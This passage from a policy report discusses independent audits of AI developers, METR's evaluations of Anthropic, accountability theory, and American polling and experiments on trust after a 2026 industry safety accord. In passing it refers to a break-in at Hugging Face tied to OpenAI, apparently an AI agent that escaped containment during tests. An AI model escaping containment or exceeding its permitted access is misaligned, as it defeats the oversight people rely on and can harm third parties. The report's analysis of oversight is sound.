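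| A firm may not audit a client whose chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit within the past year. | Yes, and it should also cover senior safety staff, since evaluators often move to developers. |
| The partner in charge must hand over after five years. | Later, perhaps. At present there are too few qualified people. |
| A public board registers audit firms, sets auditing standards and inspects their work. | Only if a law creates such a board, or the companies give an outside body similar powers. |
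| The auditor publishes an opinion on whether the accounts follow common accounting standards. | In part. Auditors could publish an opinion, but AI developers have no common safety standards. |

Companies could adopt the first three rules now by writing them into their contracts with auditors. They could also agree that the auditor's fee will not depend on the result of the audit, a rule that American accountants had followed long before Enron.

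The published opinion is especially relevant to the dispute over redactions because the accountant reads confidential contracts and bank records, while investors see only a short verdict. METR's work at Anthropic was similar. But investors, unlike METR's readers, also know which standards the accountant applied, that a public board may inspect the work, and that they may be able to sue if it was careless.

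Inspecting auditors may be the most valuable rule, but companies cannot easily adopt it alone. The public board's staff found that in about 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the audit firm had not gathered enough evidence to support some part of its opinion. The figure for all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors deliberately look for risky ones. Still, these auditors were trained accountants working to detailed standards under strict independence rules. AI auditors will be newer to their work, and so far nobody is due to inspect them. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but the accord's first audits will take place well before then.

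### Whether companies are still judging themselves

In his April 2026 paper, Rost gives a more fundamental reason to doubt that publishing more documents will make voluntary commitments credible. He rates six ways of governing AI and similar technologies, from American rules on medical devices to the companies' own promises, on six criteria from political theory. The promises rate worst, failing on four criteria: public justification, accountability, the ability of affected people to contest decisions, and the ability to cope when part of the system breaks down.

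Rost argues that with the AI companies' promises, the company writes the standard, runs the tests and decides what the results mean. If it discloses more, outsiders learn more about how it judges itself, but no outsider has the job of assessing it independently. He calls this "self-referential opacity" and contrasts it with ordinary secrecy. For example, some American courts use a commercial program to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and its maker keeps the method secret. A court could order the maker to disclose the method, and any competent statistician could then examine it.

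Rost uses three conditions for accountability: an outside body knows what the company did, can make it explain itself, and can impose consequences. He found that voluntary commitments met none of them. METR's work is a good test of this argument because most of it came out after the paper.

METR partly met the first condition at Anthropic, where it saw extensive private data, and made some progress on the second. It publicly disagreed with the company about both the February and August reports, so Anthropic was no longer the only party interpreting its own results. In May, METR expected Anthropic to revise the February report along the lines they had discussed. But METR could not force Anthropic to answer, and its only way to impose consequences was to publish criticism that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

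The redactions also fit Rost's theory less well than they might seem to. METR had seen and used the missing evidence, so it was ordinary commercial secrecy that kept it from the public, and disclosure would reduce that problem. Rost wrote that such secrecy around a highly capable system would count against his ordering of the cases. Disclosure would not have settled everything, because METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, but other experts could at least have joined the argument.

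Rost's point about who sets the standard holds up better. A company can still choose the standard even when an outside evaluator can correct its findings. METR judged the August report against a threshold that Anthropic had written, and the contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to that threshold among the changes since the previous report. Anthropic also decided whether to invite METR, what requests to refuse and what to remove.

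Rost acknowledges limits to his comparison. He assigned all the ratings himself, and the promises may have scored badly because they are voluntary rather than because the models are so capable. If so, legislators could fix much of the problem by giving an outside body the power to set standards and demand evidence, as they have done for medical devices.

Anthropic and OpenAI also chose to give METR access, so their cases are weak evidence about companies that would rather keep evaluators out. The accord calls for all six signatories to admit an outside auditor, but a company with poor controls can look for one who will ask fewer questions.

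## Can promises rebuild public trust?

Most people will never read an auditor's report on an AI company, but the companies and the government still want the public's trust. Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting that produced the September 2026 accord as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. The same day, Sam Altman said OpenAI wanted to make very confident claims about safety "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety".

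A company could relieve public anxiety without making anything safer. The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes being trusted from deserving trust. She argued in a 2013 talk that more trust is a poor aim in itself, because people can trust too much, as the investors defrauded by Bernard Madoff did. She wants people to trust only those who deserve it.

O'Neill also objects to talk of "rebuilding" trust, because trust is something other people give. An organisation can only offer them good evidence that it deserves their trust. It can do this, for example, by making itself vulnerable, as a shop does when it takes back unwanted goods without asking why. The signatories of the accord have taken little risk of that kind, since they owe nobody anything if they break it.

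### What a promise can be evidence of

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman argued that people decide whether to trust someone by judging that person's ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the one who trusts) and integrity (following principles the one who trusts finds acceptable). They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else whether or not one can monitor or control them.

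A promise is almost no evidence of ability. A company can sincerely promise to contain its AI agents during tests and still lack the skill to do it. A promise is also weak evidence of goodwill, because a company that cares only about profit can sign the same document as one that cares about the public. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra was better evidence, since the company gave something up by doing so.

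Promises are most useful for judging a company's integrity, because people can compare them with what the company later does. They can make that comparison only once the company has to act, so the public learned very little about the integrity of the six companies when they signed the accord. It will learn more once the first deadlines pass at the end of December.

### What Americans tell pollsters

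In July 2023, the month of the first White House commitments, YouGov polled about 1,000 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. Of those voters, 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI themselves.

Americans' wider worries about AI had grown quickly by then. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, the Pew Research Center found that 38% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share had risen to 52% by August 2023 and was still about half in 2025.

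Trust in companies has moved less. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* reports that 21% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly in 2023, and 31% did in May 2025, when Gallup surveyed 3,007 adults. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the figure then fell to 27%. "Businesses" could include a supermarket that uses a chatbot, so these answers are only a rough guide to what people think of OpenAI or Google.

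Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). It found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62%.

The overall figure for companies is unchanged, but Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows that the two parties' answers moved in opposite directions.

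| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Between the two surveys, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. People's answers about government probably depend a good deal on who is running it, and some of that partisanship may have spread to their answers about companies that now work closely with the White House. If so, an agreement signed by a president will reassure his supporters more than his opponents, whatever it contains.

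Low trust has not stopped people from using the products. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots, compared with about a third in 2024, although Pew had changed the question slightly. If a company can gain users while most people doubt that it acts responsibly, it has less commercial reason to keep its promises.

Many people are also suspicious of rules that companies write. In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that 43% thought industry-drafted regulations were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. By contrast, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release.

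### Polls around the time of the accord

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey, found that 74% of respondents had not much trust or none at all in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Quinnipiac released the poll on 30 September, the day after the signing, so most respondents had probably answered before they could hear of the accord.

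That is more distrust than Pew found in February. Opinion may have worsened in between, but the questions also differed, since Pew asked about companies and Quinnipiac about their leaders.

Two later surveys found that most Americans wanted more regulation of AI. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, surveyed Americans in early October and found that 66% wanted more regulation, six points more than in December 2025 (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Support was 62% among frequent AI users and 61% among Republicans. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports on a University of Southern California poll of 2,980 people from the same month, in which 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

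These results suggest that the accord did not satisfy the public's wish for rules, but they do not show whether it changed anyone's mind. Navigator's previous result was ten months old, and much else had happened since, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Some respondents may never have heard of the accord. To measure its effect, a pollster would have had to ask similar groups the same question just before and just after the signing, and preferably also ask whether they knew about the accord.

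### People who distrust companies and government

People can want government rules without trusting the government. In AP-NORC interviews with 2,140 adults in the five days before the signing, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). On data centres, Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 71% of respondents did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's best interest, and 59% said the same of the national government.

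Someone can consistently want more regulation and have little confidence in the regulator. Some people may distrust the government because they think it has done too little about AI, while others may see a weak regulator as better than none.

Many people would prefer someone other than AI companies to regulate AI. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to do so, 48% chose independent experts outside both government and the industry, 33% chose a new federal agency and 21% chose AI companies, while 17% trusted nobody on the list. Yet MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap between 33% and 74%, since people may accept an agency when a pollster proposes one but prefer independent experts when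 they can choose.

### How other countries compare

The broadest international comparison is *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. They surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and only 43% thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate.

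In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT, people had become less trusting and more worried even as more of them used AI. The combination of growing use and low trust is therefore not unique to American politics.

The study mainly measured trust in AI systems, which is different from trust in the companies that make them. A person may rely on a chatbot for recipes and still doubt that its maker would hold back a dangerous model. Most respondents said they would trust AI more if it came with safeguards such as human oversight or an independent check. That result calls for some caution, because KPMG sells such checks and people are not always good at predicting what would change their minds.

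### What happens when researchers vary the promise

Experiments can test this more directly by comparing people's reactions to different descriptions of a company. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, did this with 600 people in Singapore in February 2024. The study described imaginary AI companies by five features, each with three versions, giving 243 possible companies. Each participant rated 40 of them, and the researchers discarded the first 13 ratings as practice.

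One feature was whose standards the company followed. In the least demanding version, it followed its own internal standards, much as a company does when it writes a safety framework. The table shows how much the other versions changed the average rating.

| Description of the company | Compared with a company that | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Explains fully how its technology works | Explains nothing | +1.82 |
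| Explains selectively | Explains nothing | +0.87 |
| Considers the benefits to society and uses customers' feedback | Does neither | +1.52 |
| Follows international industry standards | Follows internal standards | +0.62 |
| Follows national industry standards | Follows internal standards | +0.47 |
| Makes technology that works in many complex settings | Makes technology that works only in standard settings | +0.14 |

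Participants trusted a company more when someone outside it had set the standards, and it made little difference whether those standards were national or international. But even selective explanations raised the rating almost twice as much as national standards did. Prissé and colleagues noted that nothing in the descriptions suggested the participants would understand the explanations, so the act of explaining itself seems to have reassured them.

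O'Neill would have reason to worry about that result. A company could gain more trust by publishing a selective account of its technology than by accepting an outside standard, although the standard might do more to make the company trustworthy.

The experiment has limits as a test of voluntary commitments. Every imaginary company had some standards, so the researchers could not measure the effect of having internal standards rather than none. Participants also took for granted that a company followed its standards, which is what people doubt about real companies. The sample was young and well educated, and the researchers recruited it through Telegram groups.

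Other experiments also suggest that people value outside checks. In one, with 3,002 participants, people gave companies credit for having their AI audited, but less if the company had audited itself. In a survey of 302 people for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues found that a label certifying that an AI system had passed an audit increased trust and willingness to use the system, especially when the stakes were high. In another experiment, across seven countries, people generally preferred public oversight of AI to self-regulation by companies.

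None of these experiments measured people's trust in a real AI developer before and after it made a promise. Research on trust repair provides the best evidence on what happens when a company with a damaged reputation makes a new promise.

### Trust after a failure

Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow tested the effect of promises on trust in *Promises and Lies* (2006). In their laboratory game, participants could pass money to a partner. The experimenters multiplied the money and controlled whether the partner returned a share. The partner kept everything at first and later behaved well. Participants regained their trust after a series of fair moves, and a promise to change sped up the recovery. But if the partner had also lied to them, their trust never fully returned, even after an apology, a promise and consistently fair behaviour.

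The response that best restores trust also depends on the kind of failure. In a 2004 experiment, Peter Kim and colleagues had participants watch a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was ignorance of the tax rules, but a denial worked better when the accusation was deliberate cheating. People tend to forgive a single mistake because competent people make mistakes too, but they treat a single dishonest act as evidence that the person is dishonest.

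OpenAI could present the break-in at Hugging Face as a failure of ability, which it could repair by improving its tests. But executives reportedly dismissed employees' warnings, which makes the break-in look more like a failure of goodwill. California also accuses the company of misleading the public. The 2006 experiment suggests that if people come to believe this accusation, new promises from OpenAI will do less to restore trust than they would have after an honest accident.

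Another experiment offers some support for keeping promises voluntary. In *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002), Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found that binding contracts produced more cooperation than non-binding ones. But people under binding contracts attributed their partner's good behaviour to the contract, so they had less reason to trust the partner than people with non-binding agreements, who attributed it to the partner. By the same logic, a developer that keeps a costly promise without legal pressure gives better evidence of its goodwill than one that obeys a statute.

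The public may reasonably care more about whether companies cooperate than about their motives. Under a well-enforced law, people would not need to know whether a chief executive means well. Nicole Gillespie and Graham Dietz argued in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (2009) that an organisation needs both controls that prevent another failure and actions that demonstrate its good character. The accord's auditors could provide some of these controls, and a company could demonstrate good character by doing more than the accord requires.

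These findings apply only partly to AI developers. Participants in the money game learned after each round whether their partner had been fair, whereas the public often cannot tell whether a developer has kept its word. Participants also judged a single person, while voters may blame the whole industry for what one company did. Public trust would probably recover more slowly than trust in the game, and a careful company may get little credit while a careless rival is in the news.

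### Where the distrust comes from

Some of the distrust predates ChatGPT. Pew found that the share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019, a period that included the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In August 2023, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute linked the distrust to this history, saying, "I think people have learned from the past decade of tech-enabled crises."

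This is plausible, especially for Google and Meta, which were well known long before they sold access to language models. But social media cannot easily explain why concern about AI rose by 14 points in the eight months after December 2022. People were learning what chatbots could do, and some of that was worrying in its own right.

Worry about jobs is one likely cause of the public's loss of trust. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62% to 75%, while the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. These changes are consistent with that explanation but do not prove it. Young adults may also have learned to distrust technology companies from growing up with social media.

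The effect of incidents is harder to see. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The pollster found 53% in September, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, so most of the change came before the break-in. But people did start paying more attention. Navigator Research found that the share who put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 11% in August to 21% in October.

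Data centres have given people a local reason to object. At the White House in September, Trump said technology executives had agreed to give more money to schools near data centres or take steps to reduce energy costs, and he predicted that the centres would become "very popular". The following month, Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 78% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate them. Several of the largest builders are also social media or search companies, so some of the distrust over data centres may carry over from those businesses.

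Surveys can show which worries go together and which groups hold them, but a single survey cannot show which came first. People may not know why they distrust a company and may give a pollster whichever reason is in the news. The phrase "big tech" may also make someone with no opinion about Anthropic think of Facebook. Comparing trust in Meta with trust in Anthropic, which has never run a social network, would help separate the causes of distrust, though many people know too little about Anthropic to have a view.

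How much a safety promise could achieve depends on why people distrust AI developers. If people mainly remember broken promises about privacy, developers could win some of them over by keeping new promises for several years. If people mainly fear losing their jobs, even full compliance with the accord would do little to reassure them, because its four layers of control don't address employment.
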